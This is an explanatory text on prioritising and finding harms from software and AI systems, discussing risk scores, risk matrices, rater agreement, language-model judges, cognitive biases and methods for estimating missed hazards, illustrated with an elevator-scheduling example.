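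Zhao and colleagues next asked 45 people to describe the benefits and harms of a health product. One group worked without stories, another read stories first, and a third group also discussed the stories with simulated experts. In the group without stories, 79% of the harms fell into three of 17 types: reduced health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and privacy violations. The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly the answers covered the types. Entropy would be 0 if every answer had the same type and about 4.1 if all 17 were equally common. It was 2.3 without stories, 2.9 with stories and 3.7 with stories and discussion.

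Less severe stories can therefore also broaden what people consider, although this study did not compare them directly with severe ones. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two annotators who sorted the harms agreed only moderately. An even spread of harms also doesn't guarantee good coverage, since privacy and well-being may be the main concerns for a health app.

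## How well can people and models judge which harms are worst?

Shortening a list of harms requires judging which ones are worst, whether an engineer uses FMEA scores or GPT-4o chooses two stories. "Worst" has several meanings, and a team that starts scoring before choosing one can end up with a ranking that nobody intended.

### One pair of harms, several orders

This example compares two harms that each last two weeks. The employee cannot reach her desk, and needless inspections make the 400 riders each wait two extra minutes a day. The likelihoods below are invented.

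| Measure | Stranded employee | Delayed riders | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity for each person | 80 working hours lost | 20 minutes lost | Stranded employee |
| Number of people | 1 | 400 | Delayed riders |
| Likelihood in a year | 10% | 90% | Delayed riders |
| Reversibility | She may lose her job | Delays end with the inspections | Stranded employee |
| Expected total loss | 8 hours | 120 hours | Delayed riders |

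The employee's case is 240 times worse in severity per person, but the delays are 15 times worse in expected total loss. Both calculations are correct, but adding up hours assumes that 240 people losing 20 minutes each is as bad as one person losing 80 hours. That is a value judgement, and a company with a legal duty to provide access has good reason to reject it.

The ranking can change again when a team considers whether each harm is reversible. A courier who hurts their back on the stairs might miss only three days of work, far fewer than the employee. A team that scored severity by working time lost would rank the courier's injury below the employee's harm, even though back pain can last for life.

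It therefore makes sense to record these measures separately and combine them only when a decision requires it. The usual ways of combining them work less well than they appear to.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

The risk priority number (RPN) from FMEA, for example, multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. Suppose a worn elevator could kill its passengers, and the team scores this failure 5, 2 and 2, for an RPN of 20. A technician's wasted trip across the city scores 2, 3 and 4, for an RPN of 24. If the team ranked the failures by RPN, it would deal with the wasted trip first.

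The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. *AI Harmonics* points out that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing that the two steps are equally large. The team could just as well have labelled its five severity levels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The deadly failure would then score 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 and the wasted trip 3 × 3 × 4 = 36, which reverses their order even though the team's judgements about both failures are unchanged.

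Multiplication has other odd effects. Raising a detection score from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases it by a quarter. Three five-point scales allow 125 combinations but only 30 different products, so very different failures can get the same RPN. A catastrophic failure that is frequent but obvious (5 × 4 × 1) scores 20, as does a trivial one that is equally frequent but almost impossible to notice (1 × 4 × 5).

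A *risk matrix* replaces the multiplication with a grid that has bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green, yellow or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that these grids have similar problems. The consultant Talbot (2018), listing limitations from Cox's article, writes that a matrix can clearly and correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen hazard pairs. Cox suggested that the share may be below 10%.

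A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the property company calls a likelihood "medium" from 10% to 50% a year and "high" above that, and calls a severity "medium" from 100 to 1,000 lost working days. A harm with a 45% chance of causing 900 lost days has an expected loss of 405 days, while one with a 60% chance of causing 110 lost days has an expected loss of 66. Both have medium severity, but the smaller risk falls in the higher likelihood band, so the matrix ranks it higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with an example from Cox of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard.

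Cox warned that when the rarer harms are also the more severe ones, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Lists of harms from software often follow this pattern. In an elevator system, for example, delays may happen daily, while strandings are rare and serious.

Cox also worked out when a matrix can agree with a numerical ranking, which Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. One requirement is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. So no cell in the lowest likelihood band can be red, even for catastrophic harms. That band starts at zero and therefore includes catastrophes so unlikely that their expected severity is smaller than that of some risks in green cells.

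Many organisations would insist on colouring any possible catastrophe red. This policy is defensible, but the colours then no longer represent expected severity, and people who use the matrix should know this.

Talbot still finds matrices useful for bringing some consistency to setting priorities, keeping a workshop on track and presenting complicated information at a glance. These are better reasons to display a matrix during a discussion than to divide a repair budget by its colours.

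### The usual repairs

The simplest fix is to rank by severity first, then break ties by occurrence, then by detection. This puts the deadly elevator failure ahead of the wasted trip whatever numbers the team uses as labels, because the method compares scores instead of multiplying them. The car industry moved in this direction in 2019, when its US and German trade bodies, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN in their joint FMEA handbook with a table of action priorities that gives severity the most weight.

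Ranking strictly by severity ignores how many people a harm affects and how likely it is. The stranded employee would always come before the delays, even if the delays affected 40,000 people, and a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance would come before both. A team can limit this problem by setting a minimum likelihood, if it can estimate likelihoods that small.

Another fix is to replace the scores with real quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes RISKEE, a tool in development for calculating risks from attack trees (diagrams of the steps an attacker could take). The elevator company could use its repair records to count breakdowns and days without access. For a new system or an unrecorded harm, the quantities would be guesses, and calculating with them would make them look more reliable than they are.

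Severity-first ranking also relies heavily on a single score. If one person scores a harm 2 and another scores it 5, they will produce very different lists.

### How far people agree

In the *Farsight* study, Wang and colleagues collected 989 harms from their participants and had each one rated by three people from a pool of seven. All seven raters had experience in responsible AI, four were also authors on the paper, and none knew which tool had produced which harm. They rated each harm's likelihood and its severity for the stakeholder on four-point scales. Agreement was only slightly better than chance, with an average weighted kappa between pairs of raters of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

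Members of the public agree no better. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of 234 short scenarios about harms from generative AI in the media. Six or seven people rated each scenario from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility and magnitude (how many people it affects). The average inter-rater reliability was 0.07.

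Averaging helps, but only with enough raters. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of the average of *n* raters:

reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For severity in *Farsight*, with *r* = 0.09 and three raters, the average rating has a reliability of about 0.23. This figure is rough because the formula assumes a slightly different measure from kappa, but it suggests the study could easily have missed a real change in severity. Barnett and colleagues later had 109 people each rate six scenarios from a set of 18, which gave about 36 ratings per scenario. With *r* = 0.07, the average of 36 ratings has a reliability of about 0.73, but few product teams have 36 people available to score harms.

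A reliable average also doesn't show which raters are right. Some raters may have misread a scenario, and averaging corrects for that, but others may care more about lost jobs than about political manipulation. Averaging their scores produces a compromise between values and hides their disagreement.

### The Delphi study

A *Delphi study* is meant to separate misunderstandings from real disagreement. Experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 79% of whom completed all three. The experts assessed 24 broad AI risks over the next five years. Each rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

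Instead of choosing one severity score, an expert spread 100 points over five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations and governments add no new protections:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe |
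|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages differ by only 0.05, so they barely rank these risks. The probabilities of catastrophe vary much more, although their margins of error overlap. Like the RPN, the average wrongly treats the steps between levels as equal. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, while "severe" went up to a million deaths.

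The experts tended to put the expected harm near "substantial". They disagreed most, and sharply, about how many points to give the worst, catastrophic level, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading one another's reasons.

The ranking also depended on which question the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th out of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to whatever is most prominent outside their own field, or may care about something that the severity scale doesn't measure. No more than 27% of the experts put any one risk in their top three.

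The researchers made some arbitrary choices in setting the scale. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fell between the two levels. They also put "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as a million deaths, though they concede that it might belong nearer to a hundred million. The panel may also be biased towards alarm, since AI risk specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

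Rankings of such broad risks don't help a team decide whether a stranded employee or a delayed courier is worse, but the answer format could. A scheduler who splits 100 points across severity levels, giving 70 to "minor", 25 to "substantial" and 5 to "severe", tells the team that a stranding is usually manageable but occasionally ruinous. A single score of 2 would hide the small chance of a severe outcome.

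### A ranking that survives small changes

People who cannot agree on exact scores may still agree on a rough order, and the final ranking may not depend on the details. *AI Harmonics* tested this with 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each linking a category of harm to a group of people. The researchers ranked nine groups by severity, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. A category of harm scores highly if most of its annotations concern groups near the top. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

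The researchers then swapped neighbouring groups at random, making one, two or five swaps. They ran 20 trials of the single swap and used a similar set-up for the others. The resulting rankings of harm categories hardly changed, and their rank correlations with one another were between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. The top category also stayed the same after they deleted 80% of the annotations at random.

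This is reassuring about small disagreements, but swapping neighbouring groups five times is a mild test, since completely reversing an order of nine groups takes 36 swaps. Across all possible orders, the researchers found that the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. One ranking of harms can therefore serve people who disagree about whether vulnerable groups should rank just above or just below the public sector, but not people with fundamentally different priorities.

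The order also ranks harms by who suffers them rather than by what happens to those people, so an office worker who waits two minutes and one who falls down an elevator shaft would both count as "users". The researchers present their order as an illustration that others can replace. Their formula in effect averages rank positions, so it treats every step between neighbouring groups as equal, which is the assumption they set out to avoid by using ordinal data.

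### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 984 prompts likely to elicit harmful text. Pairs of graduate students ranked the three responses to each prompt by harmfulness, and so did three larger models current in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

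The researchers compared rankings using a measure of overlap that is 1 when two rankings are identical. The larger models' overlap with the students was 0.53 to 0.60, but their overlap with one another was 0.70 to 0.79. On 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, the students' overlap with the experts was 0.66, and the best model's was 0.57. The models also judged fewer responses harmful than the students did. For a prompt on how to rob someone, Llama gave the worst rating to text that only set the scene, while the other judges picked text with practical details.

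These models are now old, and ranking offensive or dangerous text differs from ranking stories about elevator repairs. Their high agreement still matters, because three models that give the same answer may share a bias. A team should not count them as three independent opinions.

Barnett and colleagues had better results with o3-mini, a later OpenAI model. They refined its instructions using the 234 scenarios, then tested it on the 18 scenarios with many ratings each. Its scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. Agreement between individual people was only 0.07, so the model seems to predict the average view far better than one person could. But the test was small, with 18 scenarios about three kinds of harm, and the model did worst on plausibility, the judgement that matters most for deciding whether to believe a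 scenario.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 gave consistently lower ratings than o3-mini, but the change in score between two versions of the same scenario did not differ significantly between models. A team can therefore rely more on one model's judgment of which of two harms is worse than on its absolute scores, such as "4 out of 5". This fits the earlier test of sticky stories, in which GPT-4o and a researcher agreed least on severity.

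The policy simulation depends on such comparisons. A language model rewrites a harm scenario as if certain policies were in force, and o3-mini scores both versions. Barnett and colleagues calculate the benefit, averaged over three scenarios, as:

benefit = 0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in magnitude

The software discards a set of policies if its scenario scores below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The sum excludes plausibility. The full method also weighs the policies' benefit against their cost and considers public support for them.

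Keeping the scores separate lets a reader see and change the weights, which can affect which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy lowers severity by 2 points and magnitude by none, while another lowers severity by 1 and magnitude by 2. With weights of 0.65 for severity and 0.35 for magnitude, the benefits are 1.30 and 1.35, so the second policy ranks higher. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, they are 1.50 and 1.25, so the first does. The simulation still treats steps on a five-point scale as equal, and its makers say it measures perceived harm reduction, not actual reduction.

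### How vivid detail changes perceived likelihood

Likelihood is especially hard to judge when a harm is presented as a story. Each added detail is another thing that has to happen, so it can lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a breakdown traps someone like David, the employee in the elevator story. If one in 20 such breakdowns coincides with a major company event, and one in ten of those goes viral, the full story has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, which is 1/200 of the probability of the breakdown alone.

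People often judge a specific scenario to be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student, then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

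Another of their experiments is closer to a harm scenario. One group estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. A different group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake, even though the first category includes the second. The earthquake made the flood easier to believe because it supplied a cause, as a good harm scenario does. Professional forecasters made the same error when they rated an invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations as more likely than a break for any reason.

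Some psychologists dispute that these answers show faulty reasoning. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999), argued that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and that they reason better about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had also found that the error became much rarer when they asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. The dispute makes little practical difference to a team scoring harms, because the priority list will still be wrong if a colleague writes "likely" and means "believable".

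Simply imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then rated that candidate as more likely to win. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that the effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. Students who imagined having an invented disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who had to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. Trying to imagine harms may therefore make a concrete story about a man trapped in an elevator more credible and an abstract harm such as reduced autonomy less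 so.

Feelings can also affect estimates, because people consult their overall feeling about something when they judge its risks, according to the *affect heuristic*. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who learned that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks as lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Tversky had people read a short news report of a tragic death, which raised their estimates for many unrelated dangers as well as for similar ones.

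If a disturbing story raises every estimate equally, the team will worry more without changing its order of priorities. But if the story raises only the estimate for the harm it describes, as Carroll's result suggests, whichever harms the software happened to write about will move up the list. None of these experiments used AI harm scenarios, so it is unknown how large either effect would be for developers reading about their own product.

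### Do severe stories mislead?

Critics could reasonably conclude from these experiments that sticky stories are a bad way to inform developers. The generator deliberately makes stories concrete and severe, and these qualities are the most likely to distort how people judge likelihood. A developer who has read about David may overestimate the chance of lawsuits and underestimate the daily delays.

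The reply is that the stories are meant to start a search. A developer who believes elevator software cannot hurt anyone has, in effect, put the likelihood of harm at zero, and a story that raises that estimate may make it more accurate. The story also prompts an engineer to check the ranking of rarely used elevators, and the result of that check doesn't depend on how likely the rest of the plot is.

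This reply works as long as the team replaces the story with an outline before it estimates anything. For David, the outline would be "someone who cannot use the stairs has no working elevator for more than a day". The team can then ask how often that has happened in its buildings, or how often to expect it in 100 buildings with one accessible elevator each. It helps if the person who answers hasn't read the story.

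The reply fails once the stories determine the priorities, which can happen without anyone intending it. A busy developer could copy both sticky stories into the final table of the impact assessment, propose a fix for each and submit the form. Those two harms would then receive money and attention, although nobody had compared them with the harms that the generator dropped.

The policy simulation deliberately uses stories to inform priorities. Barnett and colleagues reduce the danger by scoring plausibility separately, but their raters and model score complete narratives of a few hundred words. The conjunction fallacy suggests that such narratives can seem more plausible than they are, so a filter based on that score may let through too many implausible ones. The researchers intend their results as a starting point for deliberation and recommend further assessment of any promising policy,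 during which a team could check likelihoods against other evidence. An elevator company would need a similar check before spending its repair budget because of David's story, and it could start with its own breakdown records.

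## How can anyone tell what an analysis has missed?

A team can rank only the harms on its list. If nobody at the elevator company has thought of the employee who cannot use the stairs, no scoring method will rank her case highly. No team can measure its coverage directly, because that would require a complete list of the ways its software could hurt people, and a team with that list would not need the analysis.

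The number of entries is a poor measure of how much an analysis covers. One analyst might write that an employee cannot reach her desk, a visitor cannot reach a meeting and a courier cannot reach the fourth floor. Another might write that a floor has no working elevator, and that the usage logs show when an office is empty. The second list is shorter but covers more. Hong and colleagues merged 1,159 hazards into 50, which shows how much a count depends on how the analyst divides hazards into entries.

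### Recall and precision

Researchers who have a reference list, however imperfect, can calculate two figures:

recall = items on both lists / items on the reference list

precision = items on both lists / items in the analysis

Suppose a panel of experts has listed 60 hazards for the elevator software, and a team's analysis has 40 entries, 30 of which match the panel's. The recall is 30/60, or 50%, and the precision is 30/40, or 75%. The other ten entries may be mistakes or real hazards that the panel overlooked. Somebody has to review them before counting them as errors, because otherwise finding a new hazard lowers the precision. Recall and precision can also differ widely. *AHA!* reports that 93% of the texts described a meaningful harm. That figure resembles a precision, and it doesn't measure how many harms the tool missed.

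The Reddit study *Move Fast and Mend Things* compared its taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 sub-types with MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from published frameworks into 24 areas. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 areas, partly covered 8 and missed 3. One area was only partly covered because the taxonomy included cyberattacks but not weapons development, which MIT puts under the same heading. The taxonomy's recall against the MIT list is 54% if partial matches count for nothing and 88% if they count in full.

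A recall figure also depends on how the researchers drew their sample. A language model filtered 5.7 million Reddit posts down to 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 accepted posts and 50 rejected ones. They reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97, which correspond to 35 correct acceptances and one wrong rejection. But the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of all rejected posts described a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 and correctly kept about 400,000, for a recall of roughly 80%. This estimate is also uncertain because it rests on a single wrongly rejected post.

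### Estimating what two analysts both missed

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Software engineers use the same *capture–recapture* method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

For the elevators, suppose two analysts work separately. Ana finds 40 hazards, Ben finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Ben has found half of Ana's hazards. If he is equally good at finding the ones she missed, his 30 hazards are half of the total:

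estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so an estimated 10 remain unseen. With numbers this small, the estimate has a standard error of about 5, so a 95% range would run from 0 to about 20 unseen hazards, even if all the method's assumptions held.

The formula assumes that Ben is no more likely to find a hazard Ana found than one she missed. This is seldom true, because some hazards are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the software has 100 hazards, and each analyst has an 80% chance of finding any of the 40 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 60 obscure ones. On average, each finds 38, and about 26 of those are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 55. Since the analysts have found about 50 between them, the formula suggests they have missed about 5, when they have actually missed about 50.

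People with similar backgrounds are likely to share blind spots. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velázquez, 2025) used a survey and interviews to study the personal, organisational and media assumptions that shape how practitioners envision harm. Two engineers who both associate harmful AI with hiring software could write closely matching lists of harms for the elevators and both leave out the wheelchair user, and their agreement would look like good coverage.

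The estimate can also be too high. If Ana studies the sensors while Ben studies the scheduling, they may share only 5 hazards, and the formula would give 240. The estimate also depends on how strictly entries are matched. If a reader accepted only 15 of the 20 shared entries as the same, the estimated total would rise to 80 and the unseen hazards to 25.

Capture–recapture is still useful when analysts examine the same scope, work independently and agree in advance on when two findings count as the same. A high estimate of missed harms is then a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is only weak reassurance because blind spots the analysts share also produce low estimates.

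### Comparisons on the same system

Researchers can also apply two methods to one system and compare the hazards they find with each. Sulaman and colleagues did this for a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of a likely crash and brakes the car if necessary. They carried out an FMEA and compared its results with those of an earlier STPA.

| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
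| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| Total | 30 |

The researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results. The lists were similar in length: STPA had 22 entries and FMEA had 21, or 19 after merging two pairs that each matched a single STPA hazard. But of the 30 distinct hazards, only 11 (37%) were on both lists. STPA alone would have found 73% of the combined list, and FMEA alone 63%. Both percentages overstate coverage, because the combined list omits hazards that neither method found. The capture–recapture estimate of the total is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, which would mean that both methods missed about eight hazards.

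Only FMEA found a slow operating system and an attacker posing as a measurement device. Three of the hazards found only by STPA involve unnecessary braking and differ mainly in which signal is false, so counting them as one would reduce STPA's lead. Some of the matches are also debatable. The researchers paired FMEA's "display of warning fails" with a warning that stops too soon, and recorded STPA's missing warning as a hazard FMEA had missed. Another reader could easily have paired the failed display with the missing warning.

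The comparison also covers ease of use. Scoring the risks was the hard step in FMEA, and finding the causes was the hard step in STPA. The earlier study, *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA*, reports that STPA required moderate effort.

A single case study can't show whether a result comes from the method or from the system it was applied to. In a controlled experiment, 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They were looking for software safety requirements rather than hazards, and they found a wider range with STPA, but it took them longer. The students had little experience, so the extra time doesn't refute Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA saves time in professional use.

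*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) reports a similar trade-off. Combining STPA with its security version, STPA-Sec, could take longer than using FMVEA, an extension of FMEA that adds security weaknesses, but could also help analysts identify more hazards. The same was true of CHASSIS, a method for assessing safety and security together. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail.

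These comparisons favour STPA for systems with a lot of software. They are weaker evidence about which method a team should choose if it can use only one, since a longer list may contain more trivial hazards or finer distinctions. The eight hazards that only FMEA found in the car study are a good reason to use both.

Some recent work combines methods from the start. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients who cannot hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives helped describe the procedure. The researchers then used SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems, to look for technical and procedural deviations. Its guide words cover a service that is missing, unneeded, early, late or wrong in value. They also used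 STPA to look for unsafe actions that arise when people interact with the robot.

Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or a misunderstanding of what the robot was doing, with no broken component. The two methods served different purposes, so a small overlap between their lists would be expected and would not be a sign of many unseen hazards. The study is better evidence for dividing the work between the methods than for ranking them.

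### The evaluator effect

When two methods give different lists, the difference may come from the people who used them. In the collision avoidance study, confidence in the FMEA came from 20 years of industrial experience, while confidence in the STPA came from published literature and a course. An equally experienced STPA analyst might have found other hazards.

People who apply the same method to the same system find different problems. Usability researchers, who study how easy products are to use, call this the *evaluator effect*. *The Evaluator Effect* (Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed 11 studies of three common methods. Agreement between two evaluators was measured as the number of problems both found, divided by the number at least one of them found. Ana and Ben would score 20/50, or 40%. Average agreement in the studies ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared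 among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

Usability problems are not hazards, and direct evidence from hazard analysis is more limited. *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* (Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares STPA with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in linked activities can add up. Two authors each applied one method to a model of a community that pays for shared infrastructure, such as canals, and uses it to harvest a natural resource. They exchanged results only after finishing.

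The FRAM analyst described a sequence of activities that leads to the use of the resource, including whether there is enough political will. The STPA analyst drew control loops and identified unsafe decisions, such as spending too little on maintenance. These differences fit the aims of the methods, but only one person applied each method, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the analysts. Demmer and colleagues themselves warn that FRAM is subjective and can produce different models of the same system, because it has no standard way to collect data.

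A fairer comparison needs several analysts for each method. A product team can benefit from the evaluator effect without running a study, since two people who find different hazards will cover more together than either would alone. They should work separately before they meet, because one person's early suggestion can steer the other's search.

### Lists that look complete

A team might hope that a reviewer will notice what the analysts left out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people notice such omissions. They showed some people a full tree diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and showed others a version without three of the main branches. Both versions had a branch for "all other problems". They then asked people how many failures out of 100 would fall under each branch.

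| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | Not shown |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | Not shown |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

People who saw the full tree assigned 39% of failures to the three branches missing from the shortened tree. Those who saw the shortened tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. They spread most of the missing failures over the branches they were shown. Professional mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing, and telling people to think about omissions helped only partly.

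Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, suggested a more charitable explanation. People may remember the missing causes but stretch the remaining categories to include them, for example by treating an ignition fault as a kind of battery fault. The practical problem remains, because a manager who sees 43% beside "battery" will order batteries even though some of those faults may be in the ignition.

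In the elevator example, a reviewer who receives a table with rows for sensors, model, scheduler and technicians will probably judge it on what it contains, and nothing in it will show that the front desk is missing. A long list may be especially reassuring because it shows how much work the team has done. It would be safer to ask the reviewer to write a short list before opening the team's table, which would also provide the two independent lists needed for capture–recapture.

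The experiment also showed that the same causes seemed more important when their branch was split into two. Duplicates in a list of harms could have a similar effect. If a delay is listed separately for employees, visitors and couriers, readers may give it more weight than a stranding listed once.

### Past incidents

Records from outside the team can reveal harms that every member missed. *RiskLens* searches 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, for those relevant to a new product. *RiskLens* describes every product and incident by eight attributes, including the type of technology, the field of use, the setting and the target users. An incident scores higher the more attributes it shares with the product and the more similar their descriptions are. The tool shows the five highest-scoring incidents, and a language model writes a scenario in which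 something similar happens with the new product.

For an email marketing tool, *RiskLens* found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A search by textual similarity alone returned an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. For a digital wallet, *RiskLens* found an incident from another field, in which a chatbot service exposed users' private conversations and account details.

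GPT-4o preferred the incidents from *RiskLens* to those from the text search in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). But GPT-4o also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking, so the test partly measures GPT-4o's consistency with its own scores. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 sampled pairs, which gives the result some independent support. The comparisons measure relevance, which is closer to precision than to recall, so they don't show how many relevant incidents the tool failed to return or how many harms are missing from the database.

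The original attributes could also rank useful cases too low. Suppose a delivery company's software neglected streets with few orders. The case would be an excellent warning for the elevator team, but it would lose points because its field and users are different. The 21 people who tried *RiskLens* asked for other kinds of comparison, and the researchers added 13 attributes, including the type of harm, how the failure happened and which vulnerable groups were affected. The delivery case might rank higher with these attributes.

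GPT-4o preferred the expanded version to the text search in 91.4% of comparisons, but the researchers had also changed the judging criteria, so the figure doesn't show an improvement over 86.2%.

After using the tool, participants said they considered more kinds of risk. One started with technical problems and later added ethical and governance concerns. The study had no control group, so an hour or more of thinking about risk might have had the same effect without looking at any incidents.

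An incident gets into the database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. A stranded employee would probably blame a broken elevator or slow technicians, so many such cases could occur without any appearing in a database of AI incidents.

### News reports

News coverage is broader than an incident database, and researchers can use it to prompt or train a language model. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) draws on 91,930 English-language articles published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 news sites in 30 countries. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract 37,689 pairs from the articles, each describing an AI system and its negative effects. They used most of these pairs to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, to suggest harms for a given system.

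The trained model's suggestions were about as good as GPT-4's, and covered some categories of harm that GPT-4 had neglected. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may not have the same gaps. The study still shows that a well-written set of harms can leave out whole categories, and that comparing it with a different source can reveal the missing ones.

The researchers also tried the models on their own project, for which they had already considered biased training data and overreliance on the tool. GPT-4 added that people might lose trust in policies made with AI, and the trained model added that the tool might invent harms with no basis in reality.

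News coverage also leaves out some harms. Allaham and colleagues found no news reports of alienation or loss of agency at the level of detail they used, although both appear in the research literature. The model they trained on the news didn't suggest these harms either, so training on news can fill some gaps in an analysis while creating others. The researchers also did not correct for the outlets' politics, credibility or location, or separate reporting from opinion.

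*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used GPT-4o on a larger scale and extracted 47,731 negative impacts from 32,439 articles. That total may include the same harm several times, since many outlets may cover the same event. It also reflects what editors found newsworthy, which seldom includes events like a two-week elevator outage in one office building.

### Social media

People can complain online about harms that no journalist would cover. The Reddit posts in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, written from January 2025 to June 2026, describe several problems missing from the MIT repository. Gig workers complained about unpredictable pay set by algorithms. Office workers said their managers ordered them to use AI tools and left them to correct the output. In about 8,500 posts, people grieved over chatbot companions that companies had changed or withdrawn.

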